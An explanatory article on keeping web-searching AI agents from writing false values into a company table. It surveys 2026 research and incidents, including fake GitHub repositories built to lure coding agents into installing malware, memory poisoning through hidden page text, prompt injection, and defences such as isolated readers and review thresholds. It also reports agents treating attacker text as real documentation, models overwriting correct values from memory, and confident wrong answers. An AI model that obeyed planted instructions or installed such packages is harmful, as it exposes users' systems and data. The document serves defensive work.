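The same longform.social article also describes a campaign in which attackers wrote package documentation designed to make coding agents likely to recommend a malicious package. The documentation was meant to look believable and to suit the agent's project. This resembles the forged evidence in SearchGEO, except that the agent may run what it finds.

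### Versions that change after the check

Even a correct package name from a correct source can point to different code on different days. If an install command gives no version, the installer usually chooses the newest compatible one. A page that recommended the package in March may have been right about the March version, but the agent could install a later release, published by the original publisher or by someone who has stolen the publisher's password.

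In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting programs to language models. Bagmar and Saraf cite more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours. Although one machine can download a package many times, a bad release can clearly spread far before anyone removes it. During those hours, a pipeline pinned to an earlier version would have avoided the malicious versions, but a pipeline that requested the latest version could have received one even if every web page its agent read was accurate.

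Agents' own tools often lack a fixed version. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public agent setups on GitHub. In 260 of them, or 9.8%, the configuration named a package for a tool server (a program that gives an agent extra abilities, such as access to a database) without giving its version. Among setups that configured any tool servers, the share was 24.5%. The researchers found the repositories through channels that favour people who advertise their agent tools, so private company setups may be better or worse. They didn't measure whether any of these omissions had led to harm.

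Fixing a version also carries a risk, because old versions keep their old flaws. The agents in the setup study installed a version with a known flaw in all 270 runs. Bagmar and Saraf also cite an analysis of 117,062 dependency changes, in which agents chose versions with known flaws 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. The practical answer is to fix the exact version, check it against a database of known flaws before installing, and repeat the check on a schedule. A web search is a poor substitute for that database, since a setup guide from last year can't include a flaw found last month.

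The tool also has to enforce the fixed version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw in four popular coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, that let an attacker swap a trusted plugin for a malicious one even though the user had fixed its version. AIR advises users to update the agents, because the sites that distribute plugins can't repair the flaw. An owner can test for this kind of failure by comparing the checksums of the installed files with those of the reviewed files.

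### Malicious repositories found in 2026

The largest campaign aimed partly at AI agents came to light in July 2026. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by the security company Island, describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons or tool servers for agents. Public catalogues of AI tools listed these fakes more than 600 times. An agent that looked for confirmation in the catalogues could have found several listings for the same fake.

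Island measured more than 14 million downloads across the whole operation, but that figure doesn't show how many people ran the malware or how many of the downloads came from agents. In a sponsored item in the newsletter tl;dr sec, Island says that Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found the fake tools on their own and treated the attackers' instructions as genuine documentation. This is direct evidence that an agent's search can lead to a harmful installation, but it comes from a company promoting its own security work and gives no success rate.

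SolanaCry, reported in October, was a closer match for a pipeline that searches the web. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware*, describes a fake repository that led coding agents to install malware that gave attackers remote access to developers' Windows computers. According to Faisal, the WebSec researchers found a page, linked to that repository, that was built to rank first in searches about cryptocurrency projects. The download was already offline, so they recovered the malware from a web archive and connected it to earlier campaigns that misused NetSupport Manager, a remote-control program. Faisal doesn't say how many victims there were.

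These cases confirm that attackers now build pages and repositories for agents to find. They provide much less evidence of how often an agent looking for something else ends up running the malware. The $2,500 loss remains unusual because both the sum and the path from a retrieved page to the loss are known. An owner has less need to know the rate of malicious installations than the rate of errors in a table of cities. A pipeline can tolerate a small share of wrong addresses if someone corrects them later, but a single malicious installation can expose the passwords to every system the server connects to. Removing the package isn't enough without also changing those passwords and rebuilding the server from a clean copy.

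## When the answer becomes a record

A wrong city in a table is easy to fix once someone notices it. A bad command sometimes causes an error message, but York in Halden's row causes none, because it is a real city, correctly spelled, in a column for cities. It passes every format check, the nightly run finishes on time, and the error can stay there for years.

The row also doesn't show how uncertain the choice was. Before the write step, the scaffold had three databases that disagreed and several pages that gave York without a start date, but the table records only "York". A value that barely passed a 95% threshold looks the same as one on which every source agreed. The provenance record keeps the conflicting values, but later steps that read only the table treat York as a fact.

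Writing the value makes the claim more specific by adding a date for York that none of the agent's sources supported. Anyone who exports the row passes on the claim that Halden was in York on 31 December 2022.

### Finding 400 errors in 100,000 records

Suppose the table has 100,000 records, and the agent searched the web to settle conflicts in 4,000 of them. If 90% of its answers are right, 400 records are wrong. That is 0.4% of the table, so if every other record is correct, the owner can truthfully report an accuracy of 99.6%.

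| Rows checked | Errors expected | Plausible total, if the check finds that many |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from the whole table | 2 | About 50 to 1,400 |
| 500 from the searched rows | 50 | About 300 to 520 |

The check of the whole table has about a 13% chance of finding no errors. An owner who finds two errors may well correct them and move on. A random check would have to cover 12,500 rows to find 50 errors on average, so it takes much less work to mark every searched row in an extra column and sample those rows separately.

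The other 96,000 rows probably contain errors too. If 1% are wrong, the table has another 960 errors, and checking the searched rows will find none of them, so the owner needs both samples. The reviewer also needs the as-of date and a source other than the cited page, because someone who opens only Halden's contact page will find York and approve the row.

A small share of wrong cells can still seriously distort a result. Suppose all 400 errors are like Halden's, where the table lists a firm's current city instead of its 2022 city, and 2,000 of the firms have moved since 2022. A later program compares the table with current addresses to count the moves. It counts only 1,600, which is 20% too low, because all the errors are in the rows of firms that moved.

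### Famous records and obscure ones

The 90% in this example is a guess, and it's probably too high for obscure firms. Steiner and Bizer tested search on well-known entities, where a model can often draw on its memory as well.

In *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2027, released in November 2026 ahead of formal publication), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested how much models depend on that memory when they repair tables. They took public tables of hospitals, films and beers with known errors and replaced the names with invented ones, keeping the errors in the same cells. Some of the new names combined English words and others were meaningless syllables. Eight models received 20 rows at a time and had to return corrections.

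Nearly all the hospital errors replaced a character with an "x". The table shows the four commercial models' F1 scores for repairing names, addresses and other identifying details.

| Model | Original hospitals | Names made of words | Names made of syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

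GPT-6.1-Sol did better on the syllable names partly because the researchers had built them from only 24 syllables, and the model seems to have picked up the pattern. It restored 74 of the 95 names that could be worked out from the pattern, but only 6 of 97 damaged numbers.

Renaming also removes some information needed for repairs, so memory doesn't explain the whole drop. The film table is a cleaner test and closely resembles a pipeline conflict. In 190 rows, the year field held three consecutive years, and the middle one was right 88% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose correctly for 91% of the real films, but for only 18% when the films had word names and 13% when they had syllable names, although the candidate years were the same. With the invented films, it mostly took the first year. The other commercial models showed the same pattern.

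The prompt didn't tell the models which year to prefer, so they had little basis for choosing if they didn't recognise the film, but they still usually picked a year. A model given "Leeds, Leeds, York" for a firm it doesn't recognise may also guess, and its high accuracy on famous firms would hide the guess. A web search should help, but a firm too obscure for the model to recognise probably has few web pages too. An owner should therefore measure accuracy separately for obscure records.

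The study also suggests checking the pipeline's own data before searching the web. Baran, an older cleaning tool that isn't a language model, scored 0.91 to 0.93 on the hospitals whether or not their names were real. It had the whole table and the locations of the wrong cells, so it could find the missing value in another row about the same hospital.

When a model knows a record, it may instead overwrite a value the table is supposed to keep. Yang and colleagues assigned false directors to 57 films that the commercial models knew, such as Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, and treated those values as correct for the table. With an ordinary cleaning prompt, the models changed 68% to 100% of them to the real director. When the prompt told them to favour the table over their own knowledge, GPT-6.1-Sol changed none, but Qwen3.8-Max still changed 23. Models replaced cities much less often, at most 14%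 of the time, but a model could still overwrite a famous firm's correct 2022 headquarters if it remembers that the firm has since moved.

Fadlallah's August 2026 study concerns tables with no correct version available for comparison. It planted 30 to 33 errors in each of three datasets, covering loan applicants, patients and radiation sensors. One of the seven setups used fixed rules and no language model. The other six used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with different combinations of data summaries, executable checks, retrieved evidence and a cautious repair policy. Each setup ran three times on the damaged version of each dataset and three times on the original, for 126 runs in total.

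The fixed rules found the errors with an F1 of 0.561, compared with 0.421 for the best setup with a language model. Finding the right replacement was much harder. Of the fixed rules' repairs, 77% targeted real errors that needed repair, but none supplied the expected value. Only one setup ever supplied it, in an average of 2.8% of its repairs to such errors. The most cautious setup made no repairs. Decisions also shared few words with the evidence they cited. The average overlap was about 0.04 out of 1, though this measure is crude because a decision can paraphrase its source.

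The agents had no live search, only a fixed set of 17 records, mostly dataset descriptions, valid ranges and cleaning policies. A valid range can show that an age of 340 is wrong, but not how old the patient is. A stronger model with web access would find more replacement values, but only where someone has published them. If an agent finds plenty about how company registers work but nothing about where Halden was in 2022, a flag in the table is more useful than a guess.

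### How a wrong value spreads

Errors spread most often through table joins. If each firm in the table has 30 invoices, a program that adds the firm's city to every invoice turns 400 wrong cities into 12,000 wrong rows. Someone who finds York on 30 invoices may take them as strong evidence that the firm is there, although all 30 entries come from one cell.

A company might also train a model on the table. Neither data-cleaning study examined whether a search error affected a trained model, but Yang and colleagues found silent errors in the supposedly clean version of Rayyan, a table of biomedical articles that researchers use to score cleaning tools. The errors are typical of spreadsheet software. For example, the date 1/1/13 has become 1/13/01, and the page range 70-6 has become "Jun-70".

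When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced a damaged journal number with the one in PubMed, a database of medical papers, it got no credit because the answer key had "22-Mar", a faulty date conversion. A tool called TabClean got credit for 461 repairs, 434 of which reproduced this kind of error. A developer who chose tools by this score would favor those that repeat the error. A model trained on the same answers would probably learn the same mistake, though the study didn't test this.

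A published error can later be mistaken for evidence that it is correct. If the pipeline's owner publishes the table and a business directory copies it, a later search may find two pages that place Halden in York at the end of 2022. Both pages are dated, unlike the contact page, so under the stopping rule the agent will count two origins for York unless it traces them to the same table.

Part of this loop has happened with a made-up disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and colleagues deliberately planted a false claim online in early 2024. They published two blog posts and two preprints about "bixonimania", an invented eye condition, and at least one of the preprints stated that the whole paper was made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were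 treating the condition as real. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India later cited the preprints as genuine in a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper. Neither article establishes that a chatbot led them to the claim.

False references may be spreading in a similar way. An analysis by Nature's news team and Grounded AI, which sells tools for screening references, suggests that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid references generated by AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) points out that once later papers repeat such a reference, it appears to have a citation history and becomes harder to correct.

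Liu (2026) tested this loop in *When Generated Information Returns*. Four models wrote short articles about twelve facts, using a mix of true and false accounts that were mostly false. In one version, each round's articles became part of the next round's source material. In the other, outside accounts took their place. By the final round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim with the loop, compared with 85 without it. But fewer articles endorsed the claim with the loop (14) than without it (22).

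The articles had become more cautious but still repeated the error, often attributing it to other people. Extracting a single value from them would lose that caution. The difference of seven articles is small, though, and six of them came from one model, Kimi-K2.6.

More pages also don't necessarily mean more evidence. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten real pages for each of 1,000 questions, then gradually added 20 machine-written pages per question that combined the real pages' content. By the end, the machine-written pages made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy stayed at roughly 68% to 70%, so an owner who watched only accuracy wouldn't have noticed that most of the results were rewrites.

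Yu and colleagues also added pages with deliberate factual errors. These pages ended up with 19% of the top ten places under a keyword-based ranking method and almost none under a language-model ranker. Accuracy fell by no more than about 3 percentage points.

### Agents that remember the error

Some agents keep notes between tasks. An agent that writes "Halden's headquarters is in York" after the first run may reuse the note for another table without searching again. Notes can also omit the limits of the original statement. The note about Halden could lose its date, for example. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user's remark that there was "no need to check with me" becomes a general rule against asking for confirmation.

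An attacker could plant a false answer for an agent to save and reuse. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's August 2026 analysis for the security company Forcepoint, describes a travel assistant that reads a web page about flight disruption. Hidden text on the page names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, when the user's flight is cancelled, the assistant recommends the fake company. Faizan made up the scenario and calls it a concept, not a full attack. The accompanying code is a simplified simulation, so it doesn't show how often a real assistant would save and recommend the fake company.

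In laboratory tests, an attack called MINJA got false records into AI agents' memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. But a later paper noted that the tests took place under idealised conditions, and the models used, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

Companies have also tried this on real users. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to make AI assistants remember a business, often as a trusted source. The companies hid the prompts behind links that looked helpful, such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft doesn't report how many attempts worked. In a pipeline, a false note about which source to trust would be worse than a false note about Halden, because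 it could affect thousands of rows.

Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a model rate each new note five times on how well the available evidence supported it, and saved the note only if the average was at least 0.7 out of 1. In two tests based on real conversations, half the candidate notes were deliberately false. After the check, 34.1% of the saved notes were false in the first test and 36.7% in the second. The check also rejected 42% of the true notes in the first test and 7% in the second. It wouldn't catch an undated note about York, because the contact page supports it.

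Such a check can backfire if it compares new notes with a memory that is already mostly false. In both conversation tests, Zhang and Li had put the correct facts into memory beforehand. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answered from their own records, added each answer to them and never deleted anything. The researchers started 220 runs with 90% false records. The records ended up mostly false in 173 runs, mostly true in 39 and in between in eight. A check for consistency with the existing records brought the false share to about 99% for every model, because it favoured the false majority.

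Adding verified records early helped more than adding them later. These results come mainly from artificial worlds where the agent read records at random, and they changed considerably with a more realistic retrieval method. They are still a good reason to correct a false note soon, before the agent writes others that depend on it.

### What it takes to undo an error

Changing York back to Leeds corrects only the original cell. The owner also has to find every place that York has reached.

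| Where York is now | What removing it requires |
|---|---|
| The company table | The previous values, or independent evidence for Leeds |
| Joined tables and reports | Rebuilding them and telling anyone who acted on them |
| A trained model | Correcting the training data, then retraining and retesting the model |
| Published pages | Correcting the owner's page and asking other sites to correct their copies |
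| The agent's memory | Deleting the note and any later notes based on it |

The first row is easy to restore if the pipeline kept the old values. In Fadlallah's study, the setups that could change data did so through reversible scripts, and all 72 scripts ran successfully. But a reversible script can restore only the table it changed. To find the copies, the owner needs a record of which programs read the table and when.

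Published copies are the hardest to remove, because other people control them. The preprint server took down both bixonimania papers, but that didn't correct the paper that had cited them. Liu also tried removing only the false detail from the returning articles. New articles repeated the error without rejecting it in 72 of 96 cases, compared with 71 when the detail was still there. In one example, the edit removed Houston, the false location of a NASA briefing, but the next article named Houston again because other accounts still mentioned it.

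Memory has a similar problem if the agent only adds notes, because the false note remains alongside its correction. *MemoryGraft* (2025) found that planted memories continue to influence an agent until someone cleans or rebuilds the memory store. Deleting one note may not be enough if the agent has already used it to write others, so each note needs a link to the notes and pages it came from.

The owner should also look for other errors with the same cause. If Halden's error came from a prompt without a year, the owner can use the provenance records to find every value that the same version of the scaffold chose. This leaves at most 4,000 rows to recheck instead of 100,000. The owner needs to correct the prompt too, or the next nightly run will find the same conflict, repeat the search and put York back in the table.

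## Limiting what an unverified answer can change

However well the pipeline searches and weighs its sources, it will sometimes choose York, so the owner also has to limit how far a wrong answer can spread before someone catches it. The table lists seven safeguards in the order a value would pass them before reaching Halden's row.

| Safeguard | Fault it stops | Fault it lets through | Main cost |
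|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sources for each column | Claims from unknown sites | An old or hacked page on an approved site | More conflicts stay open |
| A reader that can search but not write | A page that tells the agent to change other data | A false value in the reader's answer | Extra model calls and code |
| Output restricted to permitted values | Commands, links and forbidden settings | A plausible wrong city | Free-text fields need another method |
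| Check by fixed rules | Impossible values and values without a date | A false page with consistent dates | Someone has to write the rules and handle false alarms |
| Holding area | Errors that form a pattern across many rows | A single error that nobody reviews | Later data and reviewers' time |
| Staged release | A fault that would otherwise hit every row or server | Rare errors and errors without symptoms | Two versions in use at once |
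| Tested way back | Lasting damage to the owner's own systems | Leaked passwords and decisions already made | Storage and rehearsals |

### Approved sources and content filters

The first safeguard is code that rejects any value whose supporting page isn't from a publisher on the owner's list for that column. The agent can still read other pages for leads. For example, if a blog mentions that Halden moved in 2024, the agent can use that to find the register filing, but the value must come from the filing.

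Relying on approved sites can leave some cases unsettled, because a small firm may not appear on any of them. An owner who wants to settle those cases could admit every page and use a filter to remove the misleading ones. Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested this approach in *Counter-GEO-Bench*. For each of 247 questions, they took five pages from Google's results and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one of them in two ways. Both rewrites made the page more likely to influence an AI system's answer, but one kept the facts and the other added a false claim. Three open models then answered from the pages. An answer that stated the false claim outright counted as a full success for the attack, and one that hedged it or also gave the truth counted as half.

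| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% |
| C-GEO Guard (the researchers' own) | 29.2% |

The IBM and Meta filters screen for harmful content, and a false claim about a company's address contains none. They removed less than 1% of the passages in the attacked cases. With one of the three models, Llama 4 Scout, the IBM filter made 74 answers worse and 57 better. The researchers attribute this to the filter sometimes removing accurate passages that contradicted the false claim.

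A fourth defence, from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, had the answering model check whether the retrieved passages supported its draft. This is a poor test for planted claims, because the planted page does support them. With Llama 4 Scout, the check cut the attack success rate to 0.4%, but it also refused 98.4% of the answers based on clean pages. Testing the filter only on attacks would not have revealed these refusals.

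C-GEO Guard did much better, and answers from clean pages stayed about as accurate. But the researchers had trained it on rewrites like those in the test. When they wrote the false pages from a different template, it reduced the success rate by about a third, from 50.6% to 34.4%, instead of by almost half. They also didn't test pages written to evade the detector, or several false pages that supported one another. In *GEO-Bench* (2026), a study of attempts to manipulate AI rankings, a language-model judge could detect every effective method to some degree, but at a fixed rate of false alarms it still missed many manipulated texts.

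A trained filter can therefore be a useful extra layer, but it can't replace the list. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from SearchGEO. They argue that defences need to check provenance and whether sources are independent, with prompt warnings as a supplement.

An approved list can also exclude good sources, and so can a model, like the one that rejected real OpenClaw add-ons. To reduce the harm, the owner can treat a rejected page as missing evidence, leaving the conflict open, and record which sites reviewers rely on. If a local newspaper had the right answer in twenty reviewed cases, it probably belongs on the list.

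### A reader that cannot write

An approved site can still carry a hidden instruction, for example in a reader's comment. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance on such instructions, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by technical director David C. SQL injection is an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form on a website. Developers can prevent it completely because databases have a way to accept input without ever running it as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next piece of text from everything in the prompt, whether it came from the owner or from a web page.

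For this reason, David C expects that hidden instructions may never be fully preventable, and recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. He also repeats a rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Anyone can publish a page about Halden, and the owner wouldn't let just anyone edit the company table, so the model that reads those pages shouldn't be able to edit it either. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also warns that hidden instructions become more serious when a model can use tools, and advises staff to treat AI outputs as untrusted.

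*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build such limits into a system. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What a bad page about Halden could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing, but the model can't learn anything from the page |
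| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads | Change the city that the planned write puts in the table |
| Map-reduce | A separate reader handles each page and returns a restricted answer | Spoil the answer for that page |
| Dual model | A planner with tools never sees the page; a reader without tools does | Supply a false value that the planner passes on |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before anyone reads the page | Change the values that the program handles |
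| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request after acting on it | As much as before, since this pattern guards against hostile requests |

Map-reduce fits this pipeline best. One reader reads the register filing, another reads the newspaper story, and each returns a city and the period it covers. Ordinary code then applies the stopping rule or the weighting formula. A hostile page can corrupt only the reader that processes it, so it can't make the pipeline ignore the register.

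The reader also needs very little information. In *Secure-CUA* (2026), a design for agents that operate computers, an isolated reader receives a question and one region of the screen but doesn't see the user's task. For Halden, the reader would get only the page, the company's name and the column definition, not the rival values. Withholding the rest also protects private data, because a reader that can search could send out anything it knows in a query, including Halden's credit limit. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Amazon for running agents, follows the rule that no process that can read private data may also send it.

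The simplest way to enforce the separation is not to give the reader the database password. Eisenach and colleagues go further and require a digital token for every operation that touches files, the network or other programs. A hidden instruction can't create the token, even if it changes what the model tries to do.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, measured how this kind of separation affects performance and cost. Their agents saw web pages with parts such as reviews and comments blanked out, and had to ask an isolated model about those parts. On 100 tasks across ten test websites, the agents did about as well as agents that could see everything, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the median cost per task, depending on the model and the type of task. In a separate test, none of the hidden instructions succeeded.

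Their guarantee holds only if the website's owner is honest and labels mark every part of a page where outsiders can write. *Prismata* (2026) similarly sorts a page's content by who wrote it, then removes the untrusted parts or makes them read-only. In live search, the website's owner may be the attacker, so a pipeline should treat the whole page as untrusted, which also removes the need to label its parts.

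Separation alone is not enough for a pipeline that is meant to use web pages. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for browser agents, blocks an important action if untrusted information could have influenced either the decision to act or the data used in it. Applied strictly, that rule would block every write based on a search, because even a correct "Leeds" originated on a web page. The pipeline has to let the value through at some point, so it needs further checks on the value itself.

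### Permitted values and fixed rules

The reader's answer should be as narrow as the field allows. Nikolić and colleagues let their isolated model return only a yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a list. For Halden, the list could contain British cities and "not stated", so that the reader isn't forced to guess. Code would reject an answer that isn't on the list, such as an instruction to delete the table, but it would accept York from a false page because York is on the list.

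The same safeguard does more for settings, because the owner can leave dangerous values out. The agent that met the certificate error could be allowed to choose only between "install the certificate supplied by the company" and "ask a person". It then couldn't choose to switch off the check, however many web pages recommended it. The owner can also set a minimum and maximum for a timeout and limit packages to a list of reviewed versions.

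Free text is harder to limit. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues on GitLab, a site for software projects, some tasks required a phrase from a page, such as the name of a requested feature. The agents could solve these only when the isolated model was allowed to return text and a user approved it. If a pipeline fills a column with company descriptions, a person would have to approve every row, or its operators would have to accept the risk of using unapproved text.

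If the pipeline rejects an answer, the message to the agent shouldn't contain the rejected text, because that text could carry a hidden instruction to a model with more privileges. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) solves this with a fixed rejection reason that quotes no content.

Next, fixed rules compare the value with other information. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, gives the example of checking that an invoice's total matches its subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. This check can fail even when the software read the invoice correctly, because the supplier may have added it up wrongly, and misread figures can still pass by chance.

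For Halden, the most valuable fixed rule is the stopping rule's requirement that a page's dates cover the as-of date. The page that gives York as the city doesn't meet it. Of the seven safeguards, this is the first that would have stopped the original error. The earlier ones would have missed it because the company's own website could easily be an approved source, no hidden instruction was involved, and York is a permitted city. The date rule can't stop an error that comes from a blog falsely stating that Halden has been in York since 2021.

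### The holding area and the review threshold

A value that passes every rule still shouldn't go straight into the table. The pipeline can first put it, with its provenance record, in a separate holding table that no later program reads. Keeping values there for a few hours makes it possible to examine the whole night's values together. If the agent chose the newest record in 95% of the conflicts for a table about 2022, something is probably wrong with the date, though the problem wouldn't be visible in any single row. If forty unrelated firms appear to have moved to the same street, someone may have planted false web pages.

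The owner then has to decide which values a person should review. Let $p$ be the chance that a value is wrong, $C$ the cost of a review and $L$ the loss from writing a wrong value. Writing the value automatically has an expected loss of $pL$. If the reviewer is always right, sending it to a person costs $C$ and nothing more. Writing automatically is cheaper when

$$pL < C, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{C}{L}$$

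Suppose a review costs $5. If a wrong city costs $200 to find and correct, skipping the review saves money only when the chance of error is below 5/200, or 2.5%. If a wrong setting could cost $50,000, the limit drops to 0.01%, so a single threshold for all columns makes little sense.

The idea goes back to a 1970 rule by Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule and points out that the exact probability doesn't matter. If the required accuracy is 97.5%, the owner needs to know only that the true figure is above that, not whether it is 98% or 99.9%.

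In the earlier example, the agent settled 4,000 conflicts and got 400 wrong. At $200 each, those errors would cost $80,000, while reviewing every case would cost $20,000. The owner can spend less by reviewing only the cases where two approved sources don't agree. Suppose they agree in 3,000 cases, and only 30 of those values are wrong. Writing these values automatically would cost $6,000 in errors, and reviewing the other 1,000 cases would cost $5,000, for a total of $11,000.

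The same calculation applies to the objection about lost coverage. Suppose the approved sources can't settle 1,500 conflicts. A person can review them for $7,500. If the agent used any web page to settle them and was right 90% of the time, it would make 150 errors, which would cost $30,000 at $200 each. Using the open web would be cheaper only if each error cost less than $50.

Real reviewers make mistakes too. Lonkar includes these by adding $r$, the chance that a value is still wrong after review. Writing automatically is then cheaper when

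$$p < \frac{C}{L} + r$$

If $r$ is 1%, the limit for the $200 error rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. For the $50,000 error it rises from 0.01% to 1.01%, which should worry the owner because errors the reviewer misses would still cost an expected $500 per reviewed case. When an error would be this expensive, it's often best to keep the old setting until there is better evidence.

Reviewers' time is also limited, so Lonkar's version of the problem caps the share of cases sent to them. If no threshold meets both that cap and the error limits, the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing. Relaxing the threshold to shorten the queue would allow more errors than the limits permit.

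### Measuring the chance of error

The rule requires an accurate estimate of $p$. Asking the model how confident it is would be the easiest way to get one, but models are often confident when they are wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined 167 wrong answers from the leading models of six AI companies. The models had stated a confidence of 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of them, and below 50 for only 9%. A pipeline that accepted every answer at 80 or above would have accepted most of these errors, though these figures don't show how often a confident answer is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, so its stated confidence would be of little use for sorting them.

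Searching may make this worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared an open model with and without a search tool. On questions it got wrong in both cases, its average confidence was 0.879 without search and 0.901 with it. A version trained to search got many more questions right overall, but its confidence in its wrong answers to those same questions was 0.948. By contrast, tools that run code lowered confidence in wrong answers to mathematics problems. The model had only 3 billion parameters, and *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, describes the wider evidence on search and confidence as mixed.

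Models also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident, and newer models weren't always better calibrated. A confidence correction that works for one model could therefore be wrong for its replacement.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence is still useful for ranking cases, but too high to use as a probability without adjustment. To adjust it, an owner can collect past conflicts with known answers and count how often the agent was right when it reported 95. If it was right 88% of the time, the owner can treat a reported 95 as an 88% probability. The number of independent origins, or whether the register was among them, may rank cases better than stated confidence does.

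The number of past cases needed depends on how small the error rate has to be. If the true error rate is $\eta$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-\eta)^n$. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than $\eta$, the owner has to push this chance down to 5%, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\eta)}$$

| Loss from a wrong write | Highest acceptable error rate | Cases needed if none is wrong | Cost at $5 a case |
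|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.5% | 119 | $595 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 2,995 | $14,975 |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 | $149,780 |

The owner of a column of addresses can easily meet the requirement in the first row, though one error raises it to about 190 cases. Most owners can't meet the requirement in the last row, so a pipeline should almost never make a $50,000 decision automatically based on a web search.

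These figures also assume that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the pipeline will handle. Two hundred conflicts from one carelessly maintained directory contain much less information than two hundred from different places. An average can also hide large differences. If half the past cases were famous firms with no errors and half were obscure firms with 4% wrong, the average of 2% would pass the first threshold, although the obscure firms should go to a person. Lonkar recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases and checking it once on another. Changing the model or scaffold requires a new check.

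### Reviewers who approve by habit

The first version of the rule relied on the reviewer always being right. Several studies of programmers who supervise AI agents suggest that reviewers are often wrong and get worse with practice.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest. The agents may have improved during that time, which would justify some of the extra approvals. But the reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less, and approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period.

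Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that directly measured how often people miss dangerous commands. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding session in which Claude Code asked permission before running commands. Once per session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the usual one in the request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to promote that check, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects.

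These figures can't be applied directly to conflicts in a table, but they show how much the threshold depends on the reviewer. If a reviewer catches a share $d$ of the errors and never spoils a correct value, the chance of error after review is $r = (1-d)p$. Substituting this into Lonkar's rule, writing automatically is cheaper when

$$p < \frac{C}{dL}$$

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $200, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors gives an error-rate limit of 2.8% for automatic writes. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the limit rises to 18.4% because the review prevents so few of them, even though the automatic writes are no safer.

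The best reply to this objection is to ask for fewer and better reviews. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run single commands but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that people consider a decision more carefully when they can understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect. A reviewer of Halden's row should see "change the 2022 headquarters from Leeds to York, from a page with no start date", which would make almost anyone stop before approving it.

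Hiding the agent's choice until the reviewer has picked a city from the evidence may also help, although none of these studies tested this. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals. The owner can also slip known errors into the queue and count how many each reviewer catches to estimate $d$ directly.

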